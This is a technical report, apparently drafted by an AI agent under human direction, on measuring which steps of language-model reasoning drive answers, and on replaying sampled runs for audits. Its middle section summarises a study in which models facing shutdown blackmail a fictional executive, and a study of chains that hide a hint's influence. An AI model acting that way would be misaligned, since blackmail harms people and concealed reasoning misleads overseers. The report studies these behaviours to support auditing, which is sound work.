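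The savings are smallest where an auditor would most want accuracy. At the largest forks, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw data, and resampling only every 16 tokens missed forks altogether. The method's 90% error ranges contained the true value only about half to two-thirds of the time, so the paper recommends ignoring them. (An AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.)

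### The effect of one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in *Thought Anchors* because a single token is often too small to mean anything to a reader. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences, and sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence.

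Their first measure, resampling importance, compares the final answers of rollouts that start just before a sentence with those of rollouts that start just after it. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the pizza example, the probability of 48 is 0.90 before the first line and 0.98 after the model writes 32. If we count all wrong answers as one answer, the divergence is only 0.08. The line seems unimportant because nine in ten rollouts in the "before" group write the same line anyway.

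The second measure, counterfactual importance, corrects for this by keeping only the "before" rollouts whose replacement sentence has a different meaning. An embedding model measures the similarity by turning sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. In the pizza example, 20% of runs reach 48 after a 22, compared with 98% after a 32, and the divergence rises to 2.6. However, the sample is smaller. Only about 10 of the 100 rollouts start with something other than 32, so the 20% has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

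Sentences in which the model set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations had less, because the plan had usually determined which calculation would come next. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning at first led toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the zero in front doesn't count. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of rollouts that ended correctly rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 misses this effect, because the model hasn't carried out the plan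 yet.

Bogdan and colleagues also measure how much one sentence affects another. They take the probability that a later sentence, or one very like it, appears when the earlier sentence is present, and subtract the probability that it appears when something different replaces the earlier sentence. Their software draws the result as a graph with sentences as nodes and an arrow wherever the effect is strong.

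The arrows in this graph represent total effects, including effects that pass through other sentences, so they don't mean what arrows mean in a graphical model. If the first line of a solution influences the second and the second influences the third, the software can draw an arrow from the first to the third even if the third depends only on the second. An auditor therefore can't read missing arrows as the conditional independences that would allow checking one step at a time.

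Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise both importance measures in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. KL doesn't show whether a sentence pushed the model towards its final answer or away from it, and KL can be inflated by shifts among irrelevant answers. Counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when the model almost always writes the same sentence, as in the pizza example. They prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage, which is the probability of reaching a given answer after a step minus the probability before that step. For the first pizza line, writing 32 has an advantage of 0.08 and writing 22 has an advantage of −0.70.

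They estimated advantages from 50 rollouts per step in mathematical solutions by small Qwen3 models, and used change points to limit false alarms. In the smallest model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1. Language models that rated each step from the text alone identified such steps better than chance, but even with extra training they fell well short of the best score that the noise in the estimates would allow, especially on solutions with correct answers. In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability of its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

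Many steps have no effect because the model has already settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

### Sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence has little effect if the model writes it again soon afterwards. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still recover the right answer from the rest of the chain after researchers tampered with a single important step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to deal with this problem and applied it to a case with higher stakes than arithmetic.

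In their scenario, a model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that an executive called Kyle will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their chains of thought may include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the motive. The researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

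They started from the same counterfactual importance as before. For a sentence Sᵢ, it is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the outcome when the sentence is present, A′ is the outcome when the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ at that position, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two differ in meaning. On this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important, because the formula only requires the replacement itself to be different. The old idea is free to return later in the chain.

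To measure how persistently an idea reappears, the researchers resample from the sentence and find the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there, repeating until no close match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++, using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the sentence appears from that point on.

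Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was between 0.001 and 0.003. If a model blackmails about half the time, a divergence of that size corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points in its blackmail rate. Sentences about planning the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had much larger effects.

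An effect that small is far too small to detect for one sentence with 100 rollouts, so the figures are meaningful only as averages over many sentences. Sampling noise tends to push a KL divergence up, since it can't be negative, so noise is unlikely to be hiding a large average effect. Macar and colleagues call this a null result and do not claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves. Removing the sentence also leaves the emails in place, so the model still has the information that it will be wiped at five. The experiment tested only whether stating this in the chain makes a difference, and did not test the effect of the threat itself.

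### Edits the model could have written itself

Earlier researchers often tested a chain by inserting a sentence of their own. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In the pizza solution, replacing 32 with 22 is on-policy, because the model writes 22 in one run out of ten. Replacing 32 with 7,000 is off-policy, and the model may ignore or correct the new number.

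Researchers inserted sentences into the model's written reasoning that might discourage it from blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from different models or other chains by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences at the exact point of the edit and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had little effect on the final decision. The on-policy sentences had larger effects, and in some cases the model stopped blackmailing altogether.

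The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on the text immediately after them.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| From another chain by the same model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision tasks, the models ignored resampled sentences least often, but in mathematics they ignored them most often. So the case against handwritten edits applies to decisions like these but not to every kind of reasoning.

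The same words in the same place have the same effect whoever wrote them, as with the 38 typed into the pizza solution, so any advantage of resampled sentences must come from their wording. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responded to the plan just before it, while a typical handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go anywhere. An auditor who inserts a generic objection and sees no change has learned little about how the model would respond to a specific one.

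### Hints and nudges

A chain can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that favoured a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and selected 40 questions where the model gave the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the chain to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 rollouts after each addition.

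As the researchers moved more of the chain, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. They call this nudged reasoning. In their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the biases add up. In the rival account, the model picks the hinted answer first and then invents a justification.

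The climb is weak evidence about the hint. All 40 chains end in the hinted answer, and any chain that ends in B will make B more likely as more of the chain is included, with or without a professor's hint. A comparison with unhinted chains that end in B would be more informative. The gradual shape does count against the idea that one false sentence accounts for the whole increase. A more direct sign of nudging is that models wrote "Wait", the usual start of a correction, 30% less often when they had a hint. If the nudging account is right, an auditor who searches such a chain for the one dishonest step won't find it.

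A related experiment measured the small effects of individual sentences on a model's decision without needing a huge number of rollouts per sentence. The researchers had a model decide whether to interview applicants for a computing job, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They generated 500 chains for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings across chains. Sentences saying that the question was only whether to interview made a yes more likely, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences noting that one applicant spoke English and Spanish made a yes about six points less likely.

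On one résumé, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 points, while on another, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.3. A reader would probably expect both to count against the applicant. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between applicants with names typical of Black women and of white men, although this link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

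### The effect of a prefix and the computation behind it

All these methods measure how a prefix, the text up to some point, affects the distribution of outcomes. Each rollout uses new random draws, so the result is an average over possible runs. It doesn't show what would have happened in this particular run with the same draws, or what the network computes between the prefix and the outcome.

The gap is clearest when a step has no measurable effect. Du and colleagues imagine a model that evaluates a logical expression well enough to reach the right answer from any point in its chain. A line that works out part of the expression may be essential to the final result, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written an equivalent line anyway. A line that the network ignores also has zero advantage.

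*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes two causal structures behind a written step. In one, the computation that produces the step also affects the answer by shaping later reasoning. In the other, the answer depends mainly on the text before the step. For example, after writing "2 × 16 = 32", the network may use the 32 in the final addition, or it may already have computed 48 from the question. Replacing the 32 with 22 helps distinguish these cases, but the answer could change in either one. The network may have added 22 to 16, or it may have already computed 48 and discarded it because it conflicted with the edited line.

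## Replaying a run with the same random draws

Suppose a model writes 22 in the first line of the pizza solution and ends at 38. An auditor may want to know how often the model makes this mistake, how often it would make it if the prompt also asked it to check its multiplication, and whether that request would have prevented the mistake in this run. The auditor can answer the first two questions by resampling from the original and changed prompts and counting how many rollouts contain the mistake. The last question is a counterfactual, which resampling can't answer because every rollout uses new random draws.

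Courts have the same problem in malpractice cases. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that establishing fault means showing that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error. Records of similar patients can show the average effect of the error, but not what would have happened to this patient.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) criticises researchers who study language models for often saying "counterfactual" when they mean an intervention. For example, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) calls its audit of reasoning counterfactual, but the audit is an intervention because it contradicts one step and then generates all the later steps with new draws. The "counterfactual importance" of a sentence, described in the previous section,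 also measures the effect of an intervention, because it is an average over new draws.

### Three sampling rules with the same probabilities

Suppose a model writes token A with probability 0.6 after the original prompt and 0.3 after a changed prompt. Given the original prompt, it wrote A. Would it have written A after the changed prompt?

The answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and, after the original prompt, writes A if u is below 0.6. It wrote A, so u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The table gives three rules the program might follow after the changed prompt.

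| Rule after the changed prompt | Values of u that give A both times | Chance that A recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Write A if u is below 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Draw a fresh number and write A if it is below 0.3 | u plays no part | 0.3 |
| Write A if u is above 0.7 | none | 0 |

Under every rule, A appears in 60% of runs with the original prompt and 30% of runs with the changed one. Even running both prompts a million times would not reveal which rule the program follows. Other rules can give any value from 0 to 0.5.

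The top rule is somewhat intuitive because, under it, a change that makes A less likely never switches the result from another token to A. Statisticians call this monotonicity, and Oberst and Sontag describe it as a plausible assumption that no data can test. With only two possible tokens, monotonicity fixes the answer at 0.5.

With more than two tokens, reusing a single random number u makes the counterfactual depend on the order of the tokens, even though the order doesn't affect their probabilities. The sampling method described at the start of this report lays the tokens' probabilities end to end and picks the token whose stretch contains u. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four options, whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Option 2 came up originally, so u is between 0.25 and 0.5. After the change, the same u falls on option 3 if the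 options are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on option 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Option 3 is also an odd result, because it has become less likely while option 2 is as likely as before.

### The Gumbel-max construction

The Gumbel-max construction avoids this dependence on order by giving every token its own random number. For each token i in the vocabulary, the program draws uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). Numbers produced in this way follow the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood in a year. The program adds each gᵢ to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

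next token = argmaxᵢ (log pᵢ + gᵢ)

In the pizza solution, "32" has probability 0.9 and "22" has probability 0.1, and their logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. If the noise is 0.20 for "32" and 3.00 for "22", the totals are 0.09 and 0.70, so the model writes 22, which has the higher total. If asking the model to check its multiplication changes the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.03, the same noise gives totals of 0.17 and −0.51, and the model writes 32. The request would have prevented the mistake in this run. If the noise for "22" had been 4.50, the model would still have written 22.

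The construction picks each token with exactly the right probability. For a token with probability p, e to the power of minus its total behaves like a random waiting time for an arrival with an average rate of p. The token with the highest total has the shortest wait, so it arrives first. The chance that a given token arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Since the rates add up to 1, that chance is p.

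With two tokens, Gumbel-max agrees with the monotonic rule and gives 0.5 in the example with token A. In the four-option example, it gives option 2 again with probability about 0.77 and option 4 with probability about 0.23, regardless of the options' order, and never gives option 3. Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max has counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can switch from one option to another only if the second option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the first's.

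Gumbel-max is not the only stable construction, since later researchers found others. Ravfogel and colleagues defend choosing it with a theorem. If a program picks among three or more options by adding independent noise from one distribution to a fixed score for each, and the results have to match the softmax probabilities, then the noise must be Gumbel. But the theorem assumes that the choice works by adding noise to scores, an idea they take from a 1927 model of human judgement. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) raises a different concern, that this kind of token-by-token replay always makes the observed token more likely than it would be with a fresh draw. In the example with token A, the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The construction causes that increase, so it isn't evidence that the model was committed to A.

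Unlike with a patient, anyone with access to a language model's sampling code can read which rule it follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current inference engines, the programs that run language models, use Gumbel-max because it is efficient on graphics processors (GPUs). For a run on one of these engines, the Gumbel-max construction describes what the program actually did. But a different engine could run the same network with the same probabilities, lay those probabilities end to end, and pick the token whose segment a random number falls in. The counterfactuals would then change, so what a model would have written in a particular run depends partly on its sampler.

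### Replaying stories and incomes

Chatzi and colleagues built a sampler that can reuse the random draws from an earlier run. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up with nothing. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With new draws, the text diverged from the original after a few words. With the original draws, it matched for two more sentences, apart from small differences such as the name, before the plot changed and Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

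They repeated the comparison on answers to 2,000 questions, replacing one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. For two models, the replayed text was closer to the original than text generated with new draws. Replay with the end-to-end rule was also closer than new draws, though not as close as replay with Gumbel-max.

In the captain's story, renaming the ship brought a rival captain into the plot, and replacing "sea" with "blue" produced another happy ending. Similarly, if an auditor edits one step of a reasoning chain and the replay ends differently, the step may have mattered, or the run may have been so sensitive that almost any edit would have changed it. Replaying the run with a few irrelevant edits would help to tell these apart.

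In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues took 114 fictional people from census records the model had invented, changed each person's sex, and replayed the rest of the record with the same random draws. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. Comparing the original median incomes would have missed this, because they were identical for the two groups. Ordinary resampling could also estimate the average change in income, which doesn't depend on the sampling rule. But the share of people whose income stays the same depends on the rule, so that part of the finding reflects the choice of Gumbel-max as well as the model.

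### When nobody recorded the noise

Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text whose random draws are unknown. The token at each position must have had the highest total of model score plus noise, which limits the possible noise values. Their algorithm first draws a plausible value for the winning total. It then draws a lower total for every other token and subtracts the model's scores from the totals to get the noise. Finally, a changed model generates new text with that noise.

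Many patterns of noise could have produced the same text, so this method gives a range of possible counterfactuals with their probabilities. In the example with token A, if we know only that the model wrote A, the probability that it would have written A again is 0.5. If a log shows that u was 0.2, then under the same rule the model would certainly have written A again.

The researchers used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They altered the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and the rest still said Paris. Other details also changed. For example, one sentence originally said that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, but the replayed version said that Pope Hadrian established it in 1108. The researchers suggest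 that such changes are either side effects of the edit or associations that the model already had. Existing associations are not necessarily faults, since a museum in Rome would presumably have a different founder. Continuations of Wikipedia sentences that were unlikely to involve the Louvre provide better evidence of side effects. The replayed continuations still differed from the originals in about 10–15% of the text.

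*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student essays. A language model stands in for the student, and the recovered noise helps keep a rewritten essay close to the original. No sampler produced that noise, so it is a tool for controlling similarity, not a record of anything that happened.

### Same prompt, same seed, different text

A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the same random numbers. The text can still change, because the rounding effects described earlier alter the network's scores slightly between runs. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

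Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a language model's results can differ between replays mainly because the batch size varies. A batch is the group of users' requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level GPU programs, called kernels, split long sums into pieces in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. Many engineers blamed the parallel hardware instead, on the theory that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. That explanation is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

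The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Sampling with a fixed seed has the same weakness when the top two totals are nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens match when two parties run the same model with the same seed. In their test, both parties work from the same recorded text, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the next, as it would in a free-running replay. Even if 99.9% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, only about 37% of 1,000-token answers would match in full.

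Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. A standard kernel might split a sum of 1,000 numbers among four cores, 250 each, but use a different number of cores when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel always splits the sum into pieces of a fixed size, such as 256, with a smaller piece at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended the approach to random sampling by computing the Gumbel noise from a seed attached to each request. In its tests of the SGLang engine, one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode.

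Speed used to be the main objection to deterministic inference. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with its two faster setups and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could force its whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The slowdown has since fallen sharply. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead when generating text as negligible.

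Writing a faster kernel can also easily break batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a paper on AI agents that write kernels, reports 19 confirmed violations among 83 released artifacts. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed combination of hardware and software, because a different GPU or a new engine version can round differently.

### What a replayable log contains

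A saved transcript and a seed are not enough to replay a run. Karvonen and colleagues specify a run by its weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. An auditor also has to specify anything else that affects rounding.

| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Every input token, including hidden instructions and the results of any tools | The probabilities depend on all the earlier text |
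| The exact weights and their numerical precision | A provider may update a model without changing its name |
| Temperature, cut-offs and the sampling rule | They determine how noise turns into tokens |
| The state of the random number generator at each position | A replay can then start in the middle of the text |
| The engine's version and the type and number of GPUs | They affect rounding |
| Batch size and shape, unless the kernels are batch-invariant | They affect rounding too |
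| Every output token | The auditor can choose where to edit and check the replay against the original |

The random number generator's state matters because an auditor usually wants to change something partway through an answer. Chatzi and colleagues note that restarting from a partial answer with the original seed would apply the noise from the beginning of the answer to tokens in the middle. Their program saves the generator's state at each step, which takes 16 integers in their example. Saving the noise itself would take one number per vocabulary token at each step. Even with saved states, an edit that lengthens the text causes later tokens to receive noise originally used for other tokens, so replay works best when the replacement has as many tokens as the original.

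With standard kernels, replaying a run also depends on batch shape, which is easy to overlook. *BlockLock* (2026) makes runs reproducible with these kernels by fixing the batch size and shape, which suits an auditor who controls the machine. On a public server, the operator would have to record the shape or use batch-invariant kernels. Users of commercial models often have less information and control. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a code identifying the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" output.

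An auditor can check whether a log is genuine without reproducing it exactly. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the recorded text, adds the noise generated from the seed to the model's scores, and measures how far each recorded token's score falls below the highest score. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model or different settings cause more and larger ones. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected when the model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

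This tolerance doesn't extend to an edited replay, because there is no recorded text to follow after the edit. It is sensible to replay the run unedited first. If that doesn't reproduce the 22 and the 38, any change in an edited replay might be due to rounding.

### One run or many

Joshi and colleagues object to pursuing deterministic inference at all. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that always giving the same answer to a prompt hides it. A model can look reliable in a single run and still fail often when someone rewords the prompt. Rare, dangerous outputs may appear only after many samples, since a single test has a 99% chance of missing a harmful behavior that occurs in one run out of 100.

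The argument is sound as a criticism of testing a model once, or only with greedy decoding. It is much weaker against replay, because a deterministic engine can still sample at random. Each seed gives a different draw from the model's distribution, and each draw can be repeated. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact reproducibility is extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

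An auditor can use repeated sampling to measure how often a behaviour occurs, then use replay to help explain individual cases. For the one-in-100 behaviour, running 300 seeds would give a 95% chance of catching at least one case, and about three cases on average. The auditor could then replay each case with the same noise but a suspicious step changed, to see whether the harmful outcome still follows.

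## Which written steps the answer depends on

Replaying a run with one step changed shows whether that step mattered in that run. Someone auditing a whole solution also needs to know which steps the answer depended on, and whether it depended on the written steps at all.

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Nobody can measure this directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised several tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but acknowledged that they had no separate view of the model's real reasoning to check the results against. Most tests instead measure one of two causal properties. A step is causally necessary if the model would not have reached its answer without it. A set of steps is causally sufficient if the model reaches the answer given only those steps.

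*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts Pearl's definitions of these properties, which are counterfactual. The probability that a step s was necessary, compared with an alternative s′, is

PN = P(a different answer with s′ | the model wrote s and reached its answer)

In the pizza example, the model reaches 48 in 98% of runs after writing 32 and in 20% after writing 22. If each set of random draws were used twice, once with each number, between 78% and 80% of the sets would reach 48 with the 32 but miss it with the 22. So among runs that wrote 32 and reached 48, between 80% and 82% would have missed it with a 22, with the exact figure depending on the sampling rule.

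A chain can be faithful without being necessary. For example, a model might work out 48 internally using the same three sums it writes down, without using the written text. A chain can also influence the answer but leave out part of what produced it, like the chains that led to the answer a professor had hinted at but didn't mention the professor.

Measuring each line's necessity by deleting it can miss the effect of the whole chain when the model is strong enough to redo a missing sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reaches 48 in 98% of runs with all three lines, 98% with any one line deleted, and 60% with no lines. Each line then has no measurable necessity, and a graph based on single deletions would have no arrows into the answer, even though the three lines together raise the rate by 38 percentage points.

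### Three graphs of question, chain and answer

The graph of question, chain and answer described earlier has every possible arrow, but a particular model may not use them all. If the question affects the answer only through the chain, the answer is conditionally independent of the question given the chain. Someone could then change "two large pizzas" to "three" in the question, leave the written solution alone, and still get 48. If the question acts on the answer directly and the chain is a by-product, changing the written solution doesn't change the answer. The answer can also depend directly on both the question and the chain.

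Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the chain, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. In their truncation test, they cut each chain off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In their corruption test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. Both tests ranked the tasks in almost the same order. How often the chain changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On a logic task, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

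On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model, probably because the largest could often answer without the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later version of the test, which replaces the entire chain with three dots. It applies this version to chains that another test had classed as unfaithful because they didn't mention a hint, since such chains may still have affected the answer.

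Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether the answer depends on the chain of thought, the instruction, or both. They corrupted the chain by changing its numbers at random or negating some of its statements. Separately, they kept the chain fixed and either reworded the instruction or added a suggestion that a wrong answer was correct. If accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, they drew an arrow to the answer from the part they had changed. On GSM8K, corrupting the chain cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the suggestion had no effect. On long additions, corrupting the chain hardly changed accuracy, but the suggestion cut it from 78% to 23%.

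*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to reasoning models. The table lists counts of model-task pairs.

| Arrows into the answer | 2024: four ordinary models | 2025: five ordinary models | 2025: five reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the chain only | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| From the instruction only | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| From both | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| From neither | 5 | 8 | 1 |
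| Total | 24 | 30 | 30 |

Two of the reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had the first structure on five of six tasks. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output had it on three of six. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The counts make the labels look more reliable than they are. The two papers give GPT-4 different labels for GSM8K and for a set of logic problems. An arrow may also be missing only because there were too few questions to detect an effect. When Fu and colleagues corrupted GPT-4's chains on a logic task with 204 questions, its accuracy fell by five points, which was not significant, so they drew no arrow. They did draw one for DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell by seven points on a task with 600 questions. The question itself also never changed, so "from the chain only" means that a misleading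 suggestion had no detectable direct effect on the answer. The question may still have had one.

An arrow from the chain to the answer may represent little more than copying. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of thinking and then a short solution. On multiplication problems, replacing the thinking with random content left its accuracy at 99%, while doing the same to the short solution reduced accuracy to 65%. The model may have copied its answer from the end of the solution, in which case the arrow doesn't show which earlier steps produced that answer.

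### Deleting steps singly and in groups

The later paper *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted individual steps from four models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A judge model then answered from the remaining text, and its answer stayed the same for more than 90% of the deleted steps. The steps whose deletion changed the answer were not concentrated in the hardest problems.

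In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They measured how often deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning changed the answer, and how often one sentence alone was enough to recover it. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time, and Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative. It changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini 74–88% of the time on five tasks, which they take as a sign of genuine reasoning.

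The o4-mini result is hard to believe. One task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when given a single sentence of its reasoning. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 3% on the same task when it had to answer without a chain of thought, and 0% when the researchers tried other prompts to rule out a formatting problem. More likely, the software often failed to get a readable answer and counted this as a change or an error. Claude's low figure is more plausible, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was decorative, because a strong model that can restore any missing sentence would get the same score.

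Results for similar models also conflict. Basu and Chakraborty report that deleting a sentence changed the answers of two DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K more than 90% of the time, whereas *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found more than 90% of steps dispensable for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model based on it. The two studies used different problems and different ways of getting an answer from the shortened text, so a necessity score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

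Deleting steps in groups avoids some of these problems. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the correct answer, using only problems the model usually got wrong without a chain. The researchers cut each chain off once the model could reach the answer from it and removed any sentence that revealed the answer by itself. They then tested the remaining steps one at a time, with all previously deleted steps still left out, and deleted a step only if at least four of five completions were correct without it.

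Across five models and two sets of problems, an average of 18% to 31% of the shortened chain remained. Deleting steps in random order left 22–33%, which suggests that a typical chain contains several small sets of steps, each enough to support the answer. A step can be essential in one of these sets but dispensable in the full chain, so whether it is necessary depends on what other text is present.

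### Drawing arrows between steps

To draw arrows between individual steps, one has to intervene on each step and measure the effect on every later one. The arrows in *Thought Anchors* came from resampling, and they include effects that pass through other sentences. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which analyses a single finished text. Its nodes are units such as sentences, taken from the question, the chain and the answer. The program deletes a unit, leaves all the other text as it was, and runs the network once to see how probable each later unit has become. It then fits a linear structural causal model:

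average log-probability of unit t = γₜ + Σₛ βₛₜ × (1 if unit s is present, 0 if not) + noise

The sum is over all earlier units, and βₛₜ is the weight of the arrow from s to t. By default, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty for large weights, each β is then the drop in the average log-probability of t's tokens when s is deleted, and the structural causal model is a table of these drops. For example, if the tokens in "32 + 16 = 48" have an average log-probability of −0.1 with the first line in place and −0.9 without it, the arrow from the first line to the last has a weight of 0.8.

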